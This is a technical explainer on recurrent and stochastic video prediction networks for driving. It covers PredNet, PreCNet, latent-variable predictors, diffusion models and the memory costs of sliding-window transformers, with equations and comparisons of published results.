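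To test this, Shi and colleagues used short clips of two handwritten digits bouncing around a square. A fully connected LSTM had 142.7 million parameters and a prediction loss of 4,832, while a three-layer ConvLSTM had 7.6 million parameters and a loss of 3,671. They also took a two-layer ConvLSTM and shrank the window it applies to the previous state to a single pixel. The loss rose from 3,734 to 4,783, even though this network had slightly more parameters and a larger window on its input. Each position's new state evidently has to use the previous states of its neighbours.

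The window also limits how fast a feature can move through the memory. A 3-by-3 window reaches one pixel in each direction per frame. The post in the earlier example, 10 m ahead and 2 m to the side, moves about 32 pixels in a tenth of a second in the original Caltech image, or about 9 pixels after shrinking to PredNet's image size. One ConvLSTM layer at full resolution cannot follow it. At an eighth of that resolution, the same movement is only about one pixel, which is one reason video predictors stack several layers, each working on a coarser grid than the one below. *ContextVP* calls the parts of past frames that a pixel's forecast cannot draw on "blind spots", and notes that they are largest in the most recent frames, because information from those frames has had the least time to spread.

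A moving camera makes prediction even harder because the third equation keeps each entry of the old cell at its own position in the grid. If the car moves and the van shifts across the image, the memory of the hidden cyclist doesn't shift with it. The network has to use the convolutions on hₜ₋₁ to rewrite that memory in a new place at every frame. A ConvLSTM can learn to do this, but the equations don't guarantee that it will.

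The edges of the image are another weak point, because a window there extends past the stored state. Shi and colleagues fill the missing area with zeros, which they interpret as having no prior knowledge of what lies outside. That is reasonable for radar maps, but when a car turns, new scenery enters at the edge in every frame.

A further convolution turns the hidden state into the predicted image. Researchers then had to decide how to arrange several ConvLSTMs in one network.

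### PredNet

PredNet, which Lotter and colleagues published in 2016, became a common baseline for video prediction. Its design comes from predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience. In this theory, higher areas of the brain continually predict the activity of lower areas, which send back only the difference between the prediction and their actual activity.

PredNet has a stack of layers, numbered from l = 0 at the bottom. Each layer contains four groups of units:

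- The target Aₗ is what the layer has to predict. In the bottom layer it is the camera image.
- The representation Rₗ is a ConvLSTM, and holds the layer's memory.
- The prediction Âₗ is the layer's estimate of its target.
- The error Eₗ is the difference between the two.

For every frame, the network makes one pass down the stack and one pass up.

**1. Down: update the memory.** Before frame t arrives, each layer updates its representation, starting at the top:

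Rₗᵗ = ConvLSTM(Eₗᵗ⁻¹, Rₗᵗ⁻¹, Upsample(Rₗ₊₁ᵗ))

Each layer computes its new state from its error at the previous frame, its previous state, and the new state of the layer above, enlarged to fit the finer grid. The top layer uses only the first two.

**2. Up: predict.** At each layer, starting at the bottom, a convolution turns the representation into a prediction:

Âₗᵗ = ReLU(Conv(Rₗᵗ))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the bottom layer, its output is the forecast image, and the network also caps each value at the maximum pixel brightness.

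**3. Up: compare.** The network subtracts the prediction from the target, and stores positive and negative differences separately:

Eₗᵗ = [ReLU(Aₗᵗ − Âₗᵗ); ReLU(Âₗᵗ − Aₗᵗ)]

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.7 and the forecast was 0.5, the two entries are 0.2 and 0.

**4. Up: pass on the error.** The error becomes the target of the next layer, after a convolution and a step called max-pooling, which halves the resolution by keeping the largest value in each small block:

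Aₗ₊₁ᵗ = MaxPool(ReLU(Conv(Eₗᵗ)))

The next layer then repeats steps 2 to 4. The bottom layer predicts an image, while each higher layer predicts a processed version of the errors from the layer directly below it.

Training minimises a weighted sum of all the errors:

L = Σₜ λₜ Σₗ (λₗ / nₗ) Σ Eₗᵗ

The innermost sum, over the nₗ error units of layer l, adds up absolute differences. The weights λₜ and λₗ set how much each frame and each layer counts. The first frame gets a weight of zero because the memory starts empty and the first forecast is a uniform image. Lotter and colleagues got the best forecasts by counting only the bottom layer.

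The case for passing errors upward is that the network has already predicted most of the picture, so the higher layers receive only what it got wrong. A correctly forecast road surface produces zero error, while a car that moves further than expected shows up clearly in the error. If the layers passed on their full activations (their ordinary outputs), the car would be one detail among everything the network had predicted correctly. The drawback of passing only errors is that the higher layers must rely on memory for any object that was predicted correctly. *Pyramidal Predictive Network* argues that the higher layers also need the incoming images, and its alternative design passes up both the errors and the images.

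### Testing the design on driving video

Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet on KITTI and tested it on Caltech Pedestrian. They also built control networks with parts of the design changed. They trained each design with five different sets of values for settings such as the number of layers and filter size. The main comparison uses the values they had picked for PredNet.

| Network | Mean squared error | Average over five settings |
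|---|---|---|
| PredNet | 0.00313 | 0.00333 |
| Positive and negative errors not separated | 0.00320 | 0.00337 |
| Errors passed from the bottom layer only | 0.00341 | 0.00361 |
| Activations passed, no errors | 0.00367 | 0.00391 |
| Activations passed, split into positive and negative | 0.00371 | 0.00384 |
| Activations passed, twice as many filters | 0.00382 | 0.00397 |
| Copy the last frame | 0.00795 | – |

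Passing errors instead of only activations cuts the mean squared error by 15%, from 0.00367 to 0.00313. Adding filters to the activation-only network did not close the gap and made the network overfit. About half of the gain comes from passing errors at the bottom layer alone. Across settings, PredNet's average error is lower than the lowest error of any network that passes only activations.

Still, the network without error passing achieves almost 90% of PredNet's improvement over copying, so most of the benefit comes from having a trained stack of ConvLSTMs. *ContextVP* supports this with a plain stack of 20 ConvLSTM layers that passes no errors. On the first frame after ten observed ones, this stack has an error of 0.00226, compared with 0.00242 for the trained PredNet. The comparison is not exact, because the stack has 9.0 million parameters and PredNet has 6.9 million, but error passing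 is not essential.

There is also doubt that PredNet works as the theory describes. If each layer accounted for part of the signal, the errors should shrink towards the top of the stack, and training every layer to reduce its own error should help. The 2019 review *PredNet and Predictive Coding* found that the average error grows towards the top, and that including every layer's error in training makes the forecasts worse. Lotter and colleagues had also seen worse forecasts, with an error of 0.00333, when they gave the upper layers' errors a small weight in training. The review concludes that the upper layers act together as one deep network that processes the bottom layer's error and gives that layer context. It also found that predictions of moving objects improved only when the top layers could take in the whole image. Otherwise, the network just blurred the area around the movement.

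### Reading the steering angle from the memory

For their steering experiment, Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet on 11 comma.ai videos, about seven hours of mostly motorway driving. They then froze the network and fitted a single linear layer to estimate the current steering angle from the representation units after ten frames.

With 1,000 labelled examples, this simple readout explained 74% of the variance in the steering angle. With 25,000, its mean squared error was 2.14 square degrees (a typical error of about 1.5 degrees). A network that comma.ai designed for the task and trained on 396,000 labelled frames had a mean squared error of about 4 square degrees. However, that network processed only one frame at a time, and a single frame doesn't show how fast the view is turning.

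The readout measures the car's current steering angle. A predictor of driving video has to represent the car's turning because turning shifts the whole picture, so it makes sense that this angle is easy to recover. The result does not show that the memory also contains what a driver needs to choose an angle, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross.

The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because its frames came from the same drives as the training data, often with much the same road and light. Lotter and colleagues tested on a continuous stretch of each of the 11 videos and trained on the rest, except for ten frames on either side of that stretch. A test on new drives would better measure how well the readout generalises.

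PredNet's variants ranked differently on steering than on rotating faces, which Lotter and colleagues used in a simpler experiment. Including the upper layers' errors in the training loss made the steering estimates worse but helped the network recognise faces from new angles. The details of the training loss evidently affect what a network learns from prediction, even when they barely change its forecasts.

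### Does PredNet only copy earlier frames?

*Pyramidal Predictive Network* argues that on the Caltech Pedestrian dataset, PredNet is "just reproducing previous frames instead of making predictions", which would make its sharp images worthless as forecasts.

When predicting a single frame ahead, PredNet does more than copy the last frame, because its error is only 39% of the error from copying. Some of its forecasts could still be copies, but even if all the others were perfect, the copied ones could account for at most 39% of the total error from copying. PredNet must therefore predict at least some of the change in the clips where a lot changes, though it could still copy in most clips if little moves in them.

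Lotter and colleagues also shuffled the order of the frames in a test clip. PredNet's forecasts became blurry and mostly resembled the previous frame. PredNet therefore seems to use the motion across several frames when they are in the right order, and it does something like copying the previous frame when that motion makes no sense.

The copying reported in the 2019 review occurred on everyday videos of people handling objects. PredNet continued motion that was smooth and steady, and otherwise blurred the moving region. Because many of these videos contain long still stretches, copying is the best way to reduce the average error, according to the review. KITTI has much more continuous motion, so learning how scenes change does more to reduce the error.

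The objection in *Pyramidal Predictive Network* is stronger than these figures suggest, because it concerns longer forecasts from a PredNet retrained for that paper. The 2019 review likewise found that PredNet reverts to copying after two steps of a rollout, although Lotter and colleagues reported errors well below those from copying after additional training on rollouts. According to the 2022 paper, the frames in its Caltech data change much less from one to the next than those in KITTI, so a network trained on them may learn to repeat frames.

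The rival design beats the retrained PredNet at one frame ahead, with a structural similarity of 0.919 against 0.887 on Caltech and 0.787 against 0.642 on KITTI. It is also nearly twice as fast, because its higher layers update less often. But it differs from PredNet in several ways, including a training loss that gives extra weight to large errors, so we can't tell from these scores whether passing images upward caused the improvement. Scoring a copy of the previous frame on the same clips would show how much of PredNet's 0.887 comes from repetition.

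### PreCNet

*PreCNet*, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, keeps PredNet's components but connects them differently. An upper layer predicts the state of the layer below, as in Rao and Ballard's original neuroscience model, rather than that layer's processed errors, as in PredNet. Each layer also updates its memory twice per frame, using two ConvLSTMs that take turns and share the memory. The first update happens on the way down the network and uses the error of the layer above to produce a prediction. The layer then uses its own error to correct itself on the way back up.

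The table compares these networks on Caltech Pedestrian, one frame ahead.

| Network | Parameters | Training frames | Mean squared error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the last frame | – | – | 0.00795 | 0.779 |
| PredNet | 6.9 million | 41,000 (KITTI) | 0.00242 | 0.905 |
| 20 plain ConvLSTM layers | 9.0 million | 41,000 (KITTI) | 0.00226 | 0.913 |
| ContextVP | 8.6 million | 41,000 (KITTI) | 0.00194 | 0.921 |
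| PreCNet, small | 0.8 million | 41,000 (KITTI) | 0.00220 | 0.919 |
| PreCNet, one ConvLSTM per layer | 7.0 million | 41,000 (KITTI) | 0.00209 | 0.926 |
| PreCNet | 7.6 million | 41,000 (KITTI) | 0.00205 | 0.929 |
| PreCNet | 7.6 million | 2 million (BDD100K) | 0.00167 | 0.938 |

The small PreCNet beats PredNet with about an eighth as many parameters, so the new connections seem to matter. The second ConvLSTM in each layer adds little. Over ten training runs, the full network's error ranged from 0.00205 to 0.00220, and the error of the version with one ConvLSTM per layer falls within that range. The 0.00205 in the table is from the best run, and the median was 0.00208.

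More data helped about as much as the better design. Replacing PredNet with PreCNet reduced the error by 15%, and training on about 55 hours of BDD100K video instead of about an hour of KITTI reduced it by another 19%. Training on only 41,000 frames from BDD100K gave an error of 0.00201, almost the same as with KITTI. The improvement therefore came from the amount of video and not the choice of collection, which means the small training set researchers had used for years to compare designs had limited the performance of all of them.

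PreCNet had the best structural similarity of the networks its team compared, but it came third on mean squared error and loses its lead in longer rollouts. When a car comes into view from behind something, PreCNet does not reliably predict that the car will end, and it can extend the bodywork with a phantom part. Continuing a texture into the next few pixels is usually right and adds little error when it is wrong. Predicting that the car will end requires the network to represent it as an object of limited length, and a low next-frame error does not guarantee that. Training on BDD100K reduced the phantom parts.

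### Predicting depth and moving the picture

PredNet and PreCNet have to learn from examples how a street shifts across the image as the car drives. Mahjourian and colleagues calculated this shift instead. Their recurrent network predicts only how far away each pixel is, and ordinary geometry does the rest:

1. A stack of convolutions and ConvLSTMs takes in the video frame by frame and outputs a depth for each pixel of the current image.
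2. The system places every pixel at its depth in three-dimensional space, which gives a cloud of coloured points.
3. It moves the camera to where it will be at the next frame.
4. It projects the points back onto the image from the new position. If two points land on the same pixel, the nearer one hides the other.

For a car that drives straight ahead, the calculation is short. A pixel u to the side of the image centre, at depth Z, moves to

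u′ = u · Z / (Z − d)

where d is the distance the car travels. The post 10 m ahead starts at u = 200 pixels. After 1.4 m it is at 233. If the network put the post at 12 m instead of 10, the calculation would give 226, which is 6 pixels off. The quality of the forecast thus depends directly on the depth estimate.

The network learns depth from KITTI's laser scanner, so unlike PredNet, it cannot learn from video alone. Once trained, it needs only one camera and the car's motion. Its memory helps it judge depth because nearby things move across the image faster than distant ones, which is visible only over two or more frames. The forecasts improved most between the first and second frames, when motion first became visible, and more slowly after that.

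On KITTI, the predicted images were much sharper than those of three earlier networks that predict colours. They had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24 to 25, against 15 to 17 for the others. This ratio is a logarithmic version of the mean squared error on which higher is better, and the difference corresponds to a squared error about seven times lower. The earlier networks also received the camera's position and motion, so that information alone does not explain the advantage. However, Mahjourian and colleagues scored their method only on the pixels it predicted, which leaves out the gaps in the image where it could not make a prediction.

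The method suits the static part of a scene, such as roads, buildings and parked cars, except for thin objects such as poles, whose depth the network often gets wrong. Mahjourian and colleagues suggest that this happens because poles cover too few pixels to affect the training loss much, and because the laser measurements don't line up perfectly with the images. The method takes the camera's motion as an explicit input, so it can use the same depth map to predict what the camera would see if the car moved forward, backward or sideways. A learned predictor might ignore that input, but this method cannot.

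Moving objects are a more basic problem, because the calculation treats every point as fixed to the ground. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 15 m ahead are both driving at 50 km/h in the same direction. The car's image stays the same size, but the method predicts that the car will be 1.4 m closer a tenth of a second later, and so look about 10% larger, as if it had stopped. If the car is oncoming at the same speed, the method underestimates how fast it approaches. Mahjourian and colleagues say that their simulated views are not meant to model how individual objects move, and suggest predicting the depth of future frames to include this motion. They also propose comparing the forecast with the real next frame to detect objects that move unexpectedly, but with static geometry alone, that comparison would flag ordinary traffic too.

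The method leaves gaps in newly visible areas because it has no points to project there. When the camera is about to pass a parked van, for example, the current image does not show the strip of pavement that will appear behind it. The method fills some of the small gaps by spreading each point over neighbouring pixels, and Mahjourian and colleagues suggest filling in the rest with other software. A gap may be the better output for a driving system, because PredNet fills the same strip with plausible pavement without marking it as a guess.

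## How does a predictor handle more than one possible future?

PredNet and the other networks described so far output one image for each future frame. If a pedestrian on the kerb may or may not step out, no single image can be right in both cases, and the training loss determines which image the network outputs. Many later predictors take random numbers as an extra input, so repeated runs from the same past frames produce different futures.

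### Why a single forecast blurs

Suppose one pixel of the next frame will have a brightness of 0.2 if the pedestrian steps out, because a dark coat will cover it, and 0.8 if the road stays visible. The odds are even. If the network outputs the value v, its expected squared error is

½(v − 0.2)² + ½(v − 0.8)²

If a pixel is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 in the next frame, the prediction v = 0.5 gives the lowest expected squared error, 0.09. Picking one of the two values at random gives 0.18, because the guess is exactly right half the time and off by 0.6 otherwise. Training on squared error therefore favours a grey that occurs in neither future, which across the whole image produces a half-transparent pedestrian. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, trace the blur in predicted video to this averaging and note that the blur gets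 worse for frames further ahead.

Absolute error behaves differently because its best answer is the median. Suppose the pedestrian steps out with a probability of only 30%:

| Output | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (pedestrian) | 0.252 | 0.420 |
| 0.62 (average) | 0.076 | 0.252 |
| 0.8 (empty road) | 0.108 | 0.180 |

Under absolute error, the best forecast is a sharp picture of an empty road, without the pedestrian. PredNet's loss adds up absolute differences, so it favors this forecast. Under squared error, the pedestrian remains as a faint shadow, but the shadow is almost invisible if the event is rare. At odds of 1 in 100, the best value is 0.794, which differs from the empty road by less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

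These forecasts are the best possible under their losses, so more data or a larger network would not restore the pedestrian. A planner that searched the predicted image for people would find the road clear, although someone steps out three times in ten. A driver would slow down for that risk, but the loss measures only brightness, not the harm a mistake could cause. The sharp forecast is arguably more dangerous than the blurred one, since blur at least signals uncertainty.

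Mathieu and colleagues tried to remove the blur with adversarial training. A second network learns to distinguish real frames from predicted ones, and the predictor learns to produce frames that the second network classifies as real. The second network can easily recognise an average of two futures as artificial, so the predictor has to produce one of them instead. However, their reported results come from a predictor without random input, which always gives the same forecast for the same past. Its images are sharper but still show only one possible future.

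### Adding a random variable

A more complete remedy is to give the predictor a short list of random numbers, zₜ, that stands for whatever the past does not determine. Statisticians call zₜ a latent variable because it does not appear in the recording. (It is not the same as the latents described earlier, which are compressed frames.) In the version by Denton and Fergus (2018), in *Stochastic Video Generation with a Learned Prior*, a recurrent network computes

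x̂ₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z₁, …, zₜ)

If some values of zₜ mean that the pedestrian steps out and the others mean that the pedestrian stays, the best output for the pixel is 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so grey no longer minimises the squared error.

The difficulty is that no recording comes with the right value of zₜ. Denton and Fergus therefore train two more networks alongside the predictor:

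- The prior, p(zₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), estimates from the past frames alone which values of zₜ are likely.
- The posterior, q(zₜ | x₁, …, xₜ), also receives the frame to be predicted, so it can find values that fit what really happened.

Each outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve for every number in zₜ. During training, the predictor uses values drawn from the posterior, and all three networks adjust to maximise

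Σₜ { E_q[log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z₁, …, zₜ)] − β · KL(q(zₜ | x₁, …, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)) }

With β = 1, this is the variational lower bound, which never exceeds the log-probability the model assigns to the real video. That log-probability takes too much computation to calculate directly because it involves every possible z.

The first term is higher when the predicted frames are more accurate. E_q is an average over samples from the posterior. If the predictor models pixel errors as Gaussian with fixed variance, maximizing this term is the same as minimizing the average squared error.

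The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. It acts as a charge for any information in zₜ that the past frames did not supply. To see its effect, suppose zₜ had only two values, "steps out" and "stays", and the prior gave "steps out" a probability of π. If the pedestrian does step out, the posterior is certain of it and the charge is −log π, which is 0.69 for π = 0.5 and 4.6 for π = 0.01. If pedestrians step out in 30% of such scenes, the average charge is

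−0.3 log π − 0.7 log(1 − π)

This is smallest at π = 0.3, so in principle training teaches the prior the real odds.

If the weight β is too small, the posterior can pass a copy of the target frame through zₜ. Training errors are then low, but forecasts on the road are poor because the prior cannot supply that copy. If β is too large, the predictor makes no use of zₜ and again produces a single blurred prediction.

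The posterior is of no use at test time, because the future frame does not exist yet. The system forecasts as follows:

1. The prior computes a distribution for zₜ from the frames so far.
2. The system draws one value of zₜ at random.
3. The predictor computes the next frame from that value and its recurrent state.
4. The new frame goes back in as input, and the steps repeat.

Each rollout gives one possible future. Running the predictor again with new random draws gives another, and the share of rollouts in which a pedestrian steps into the road estimates the probability of that happening.

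Denton and Fergus tested this on handwritten digits that bounced off walls in random directions. A version without zₜ made sharp forecasts until a digit hit a wall, and then blurred it. With zₜ, each sample showed a sharp digit moving off in one plausible direction. A learned prior suits such scenes because it can be narrow while the digit travels in a straight line and wide when it hits a wall. In driving, it could be narrow on an empty motorway and wide when someone is standing at a crossing.

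Driving video was harder to predict than digits. In *Improved Conditional VRNNs for Video Prediction*, Courville, Castrejón and Ballas (2019) trained the Denton and Fergus design on Cityscapes, and it mostly repeated the last context frame. Its Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares collections of generated and real videos (lower is better), was 1,300. Using a larger decoder, the part of the network that draws the frame, lowered the FVD to 682. Replacing the single set of random numbers with three, ranging from one for the whole image to one on a fine grid, lowered it to 568. They attribute blurry samples to earlier networks being too limited to fit the data, so a random input alone is not enough.

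### Combining randomness with memory

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, split the recurrent state into a part that carries information forward exactly and a part drawn at random. This is the recurrent state-space model:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)

xₜ ~ p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn from". The first line is an ordinary recurrent update that includes the last action. The second draws the random part, and the third produces the image.

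A model with only the deterministic part would predict one future for each series of actions. If it had only the random part, it would have trouble retaining information from frame to frame. Suppose one number in the state is 1 if a cyclist is behind the van and 0 if not, and the random draw at each frame adds an error of about 0.1. After 30 frames the error has grown to about 0.55, and the two cases are hard to tell apart. A network could learn to add no error to that number, but Hafner and colleagues point out that training may not find this solution.

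They compared the designs on six simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole and making a two-legged figure walk. Both parts of the state mattered, and the system did not learn the tasks at all without the random part. They suggest one possible reason, which is that the noise adds a safety margin to the plans.

A planner can use the model without generating images, as with other models that predict in a compressed space. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the split state as a common structure for such models.

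*Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (Hu, Corrado and colleagues, 2022), from Wayve and the University of Cambridge, applied this approach to driving. Its system, MILE, was trained on 32 hours of driving by an expert program in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. MILE converts each camera image into a view from above, then compresses that view into a vector. It maximises a bound of the same form as before, with extra terms for predicting the map and the expert's acceleration and steering. The prior does not receive the expert's action, so it has to predict both what the driver will do and how the scene will change.

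Averaging is also a problem for actions. Hu and colleagues give the example of an expert who sometimes changes lane early and sometimes late. Averaging the two would mean driving along the lane marking. MILE can instead sample one complete future. For example, it produced two eight-second futures from the same moment at a green light. In one, the car drives through, and in the other, the light turns yellow and then red, and the car stops.

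In a town and weather that were not in the training data, MILE had a driving score of 61.1, compared with 46.5 for the best earlier system and 88.4 for the expert. The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. It is less clear how much of the improvement over the earlier system came from modelling several futures. When Hu and colleagues removed the term that matches posterior and prior, a separate reward for smooth, correct driving fell from 7,621 to 6,084, but the driving score rose slightly, to 63.3, because the altered system committed fewer infractions while completing less of the route. Its reward varied by about 1,400 between runs, so the fall in reward is weak evidence that modelling several futures helped.

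There is stronger evidence that MILE's memory is useful. MILE ran at 43 frames a second when it updated its state with each new image, but at only 6.2 when it recomputed the state from the last 12 images. Its driving score was about the same either way. Adding noise to the state it carried from frame to frame cut the reward by more than half, which shows that MILE relied on that state. MILE could also drive on its own predictions, without camera images, for up to 30% of the time with no loss of performance. These results come from a simulator, where traffic is more regular than on real roads.

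### Recurrence and randomness on real driving video

Villegas, Pathak and colleagues (2019), in *High Fidelity Video Prediction with Large Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested recurrence and stochasticity separately on KITTI. They built three networks from the same parts. The simplest uses stacked convolutions to compute each frame from a fixed number of earlier frames. The second adds ConvLSTMs, and the third also adds a prior and posterior like those of Denton and Fergus. They trained all three in several sizes, using absolute error as the loss.

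The images were only 64 by 64 pixels. Each network received five context frames and no information about the car's actions, and predicted the next 25 frames, or 2.5 seconds. The table gives the FVD on 148 test clips.

| Network | Smallest version | Largest version |
|---|---|---|
| No recurrence | 2,907 | 2,415 |
| ConvLSTM | 2,503 | 1,159 |
| ConvLSTM and random variable | 2,265 | 1,217 |

Among the largest networks, recurrence halved the distance. In paired comparisons, human raters found the recurrent network's video more realistic than the non-recurrent network's for 99.3% of clips. Extra size alone could not make up for the lack of recurrence, as the largest non-recurrent network did barely better than the smallest recurrent one.

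A likely reason is that from the sixth predicted frame on, the non-recurrent network's five input frames are all its own predictions. A recurrent state can still carry speed and direction from the real frames. Villegas and colleagues add that the non-recurrent network must re-estimate the motion at every step.

How much recurrence helps depends on the number of context frames, though. In a test with 20 predicted frames, the non-recurrent network scored 2,673 with five context frames and 1,408 with two, while the ConvLSTM scored 1,229 with five and 1,309 with two. Much of the gap with five frames therefore came from the non-recurrent network's poor use of the extra frames.

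The random variable made the largest network's score 5% worse. Villegas and colleagues suggest that this is because cars move mostly predictably, which leaves little for randomness to explain. That is plausible for 2.5 seconds of ordinary traffic, but the difference is too small to need an explanation. In the further test, the network with the random variable did better at five context frames, scoring 1,125 against 1,229 for the one without. Raters also preferred the random version, by 55% to 45%, although they watched the best match out of 100 samples. When Babaeizadeh, Levine and colleagues (2021) retrained the random version in *FitVid*, they got 1,613 instead of 1,217, a difference nearly seven times the 58-point gap between the two designs.

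The test was also poorly suited to showing a benefit. Its clips add up to about seven minutes of video and probably show few pedestrians stepping off a kerb unexpectedly. At this image size, the 30-pixel pedestrian from the earlier example would be about 4 pixels tall, so leaving such people out would hardly change the FVD. The result is therefore weak evidence about the rare events in which a car needs alternative futures.

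Later networks with random variables did much better on the same test. FitVid reached 885, and GHVAE, an earlier design with a hierarchy of random variables, reached 553. The random variables may not explain the improvement, because these networks differ from the 2019 ones in many other ways and no one has published a version of either without random variables. Babaeizadeh and colleagues found that FitVid's forecasts deteriorated faster in city scenes with many objects, where alternative futures matter most.

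### Drawing a sharp frame from noise

Many current driving models use diffusion, in which the random input is an entire image of noise. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists Drive-WM, DriveDreamer and Vista as examples. It contrasts them with models such as GAIA-1, which build each image from a fixed vocabulary of small pieces and can assign a probability to every option.

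To train a diffusion model, the developer takes a real next frame x, adds random noise ε, and has the network estimate the noise:

xₛ = γₛx + σₛε

L = ‖ε − ε̂(xₛ, s, past frames)‖²

The noise level s ranges from almost none to so much that the frame is unrecognisable, and γₛ and σₛ set the proportions of frame and noise at each level. To make a forecast, the system starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the image, the system removes a little of it, and the two steps repeat until a clean frame remains. Starting from different noise gives a different future.

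The loss is again a squared error, so the network still predicts an average, but the result is sharp because the average covers only the clean frames that fit the noisy one it is given. If the pixel that is 0.2 or 0.8 at even odds has a value of 0.35 after noise is added, the best estimate of its clean value depends on the typical size of the noise. With a noise size of 1, both originals are about equally likely, and the best estimate is 0.49. With a noise size of 0.1, the darker original is about 8,000 times as likely, and the best estimate is 0.20. The early steps therefore start from a blurred average, and the random starting point gradually tips the image towards one future. The network processes all the pixels together, so they can settle on the same future.

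Flow matching reaches a similar result by a more direct route. Training draws a straight line from a noise image ε to a real frame x:

xₛ = (1 − s)ε + sx

As s runs from 0 to 1, the line goes from a noise image ε to a real frame x, and the network learns the line's direction, x − ε, at points along it. To forecast, the system starts with a new noise image and moves it in small steps in the predicted direction. Where lines to different futures cross, the network learns their average direction, but fewer futures remain compatible with the image as it approaches a real frame.

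Either method can be combined with a recurrent memory. In *STDiff* (Ye and Bilodeau, 2023), a convolutional recurrent unit summarises the past motion, a random process carries that summary forward in time, and a diffusion model generates each frame from the summary and the previous frame. Ye and Bilodeau also point out that diffusion is mathematically equivalent to an infinitely deep hierarchy of latent variables, which extends the three-level hierarchy that Courville and colleagues used.

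### Sharp samples can still miss real futures

A generator that always showed the empty road in the 30% example would produce flawless images but be wrong 30% of the time. Courville and colleagues want samples to be plausible, look realistic and cover all the possible outcomes. A single convincing video cannot show that a generator covers all the outcomes.

Diffusion and flow matching learn the distribution of futures in their training data, which may differ from the distribution on the road. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gave Vista and another driving model, GEM, dashcam footage leading up to 100 real crashes that involved the car with the camera. The forecasts started between 2 and 0.5 seconds before impact, and the models often generated a future without a collision. The paper attributes this to driving datasets in which dangerous moments nearly always end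 safely, partly because the drivers who record them are good at avoiding crashes.

The paper addresses this by training on real accident videos as well as routine driving, with extra weight on the parts of the image that contain other road users. The resulting model predicts imminent collisions more faithfully and rarely predicts false ones in routine traffic. However, about 40% of its distinct training clips show crashes, a far higher share than any driver encounters. The model may be better at recognising that a crash is possible, but the share of its predicted futures that end in a crash is not a direct estimate of the risk.

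Even a model with the right probabilities can miss a possible future if the user draws too few samples. An event with a probability of 5% is absent from all 16 independent samples 44% of the time, and one with a probability of 1% is absent 85% of the time. Current models also get the probabilities wrong. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that for eleven of them, measured outcomes such as the gap to the car ahead fell outside the range of all 16 samples in 28–61% of cases, compared with the 11.8% expected of a correct model.

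## Do current driving predictors still keep a recurrent memory?

Most current driving predictors have no recurrent state. They generate the next frames from a window of recent ones, move the window forward and repeat. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, call this design stateless and contrast it with models that update a compact state at every frame, as PredNet and MILE do. Most stateless models use transformers, networks that process a whole sequence in parallel and so scale easily with more data and computing power. But a stateless transformer loses anything older than its window unless a more recent frame still shows it.

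### How a sliding window works

A typical model continues a video in four steps:

1. An autoencoder compresses each frame into a grid of latents, usually called tokens.
2. The transformer reads the tokens of the last W frames, along with the car's actions.
3. It generates the tokens of the next frame or block of frames, either one by one or all together by diffusion. A decoder turns them into images.
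4. The new tokens enter the window, the oldest ones leave, and the model returns to step 2.

The transformer reads the window by attention. From each token it computes three short vectors, called the query q, the key k and the value v. A token collects information from the others as a weighted average of their values:

output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ,  wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. The weight wⱼ is large when the query matches the key of token j. A token at the edge of a parked van can draw directly on a frame from two seconds ago that showed someone walking towards the van, so the model doesn't have to carry that information through the frames in between.

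This procedure is recurrent only in the loose sense that the model's outputs return as inputs. A two-second window at 10 frames a second contains no real frames once the model has predicted 20. According to *The Past Frames the Future* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the generator can then use older information only if it is carried through the recently generated frames or stored in a separate memory.

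Many transformers are a partial exception because they cache the keys and values of past frames to avoid recomputing them. In the deeper layers, these cached vectors already contain information from frames that were in the window when the model computed the vectors. With 24 layers and a 20-frame window, traces could in principle reach back 480 frames. But the design does nothing to preserve those traces, so they hardly count as a memory.

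### What a longer memory costs

Suppose a model has 24 layers and uses 500 tokens a frame at 10 frames a second. In each layer, a token's key and value have 2,048 numbers each, at two bytes a number. A recurrent network of the same size could instead keep one vector of 2,048 numbers per layer at each of the 500 image positions.

| History | Tokens | Stored keys and values | Recurrent state |
|---|---|---|---|
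| 2 seconds | 10,000 | 2 GB | 0.05 GB |
| 1 minute | 300,000 | 59 GB | 0.05 GB |
| 1 hour | 18 million | 3,500 GB | 0.05 GB |

These figures are for one camera, and a car with six would need about 350 GB for a minute of history. Computing time also grows with the length of the history. To generate a frame, each layer compares the 500 new tokens with every stored one, which takes 5 million comparisons for two seconds of history and 150 million for a minute. If the model recomputes the whole window instead of using a cache, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the window's length, so a minute takes 900 times as many as two seconds.

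The recurrent state stays small by discarding information. After a minute of video at 10 frames per second, it has taken in 600 frames but has room for roughly the content of one, so each new detail has to displace or blur an old one. The network also has to select what to keep before later frames show what matters. A transformer can make that selection later because it stores everything in its context window. If someone was walking by a van, for example, the transformer needs to look up who it was only when the van's edge comes into view.

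Adding memory doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model also has to find what it has stored. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (Wu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) examined models whose cache grows as the video continues. These models locate a stored frame partly by a code for how long ago it occurred, and they struggle to retrieve frames from further back than the longest interval in training. A common remedy is to compress the distant past into a fixed-size summary. In the architecture the paper evaluates, compressing old frames without correcting the time codes gave the same results as dropping them.

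### Four driving models and the history they read

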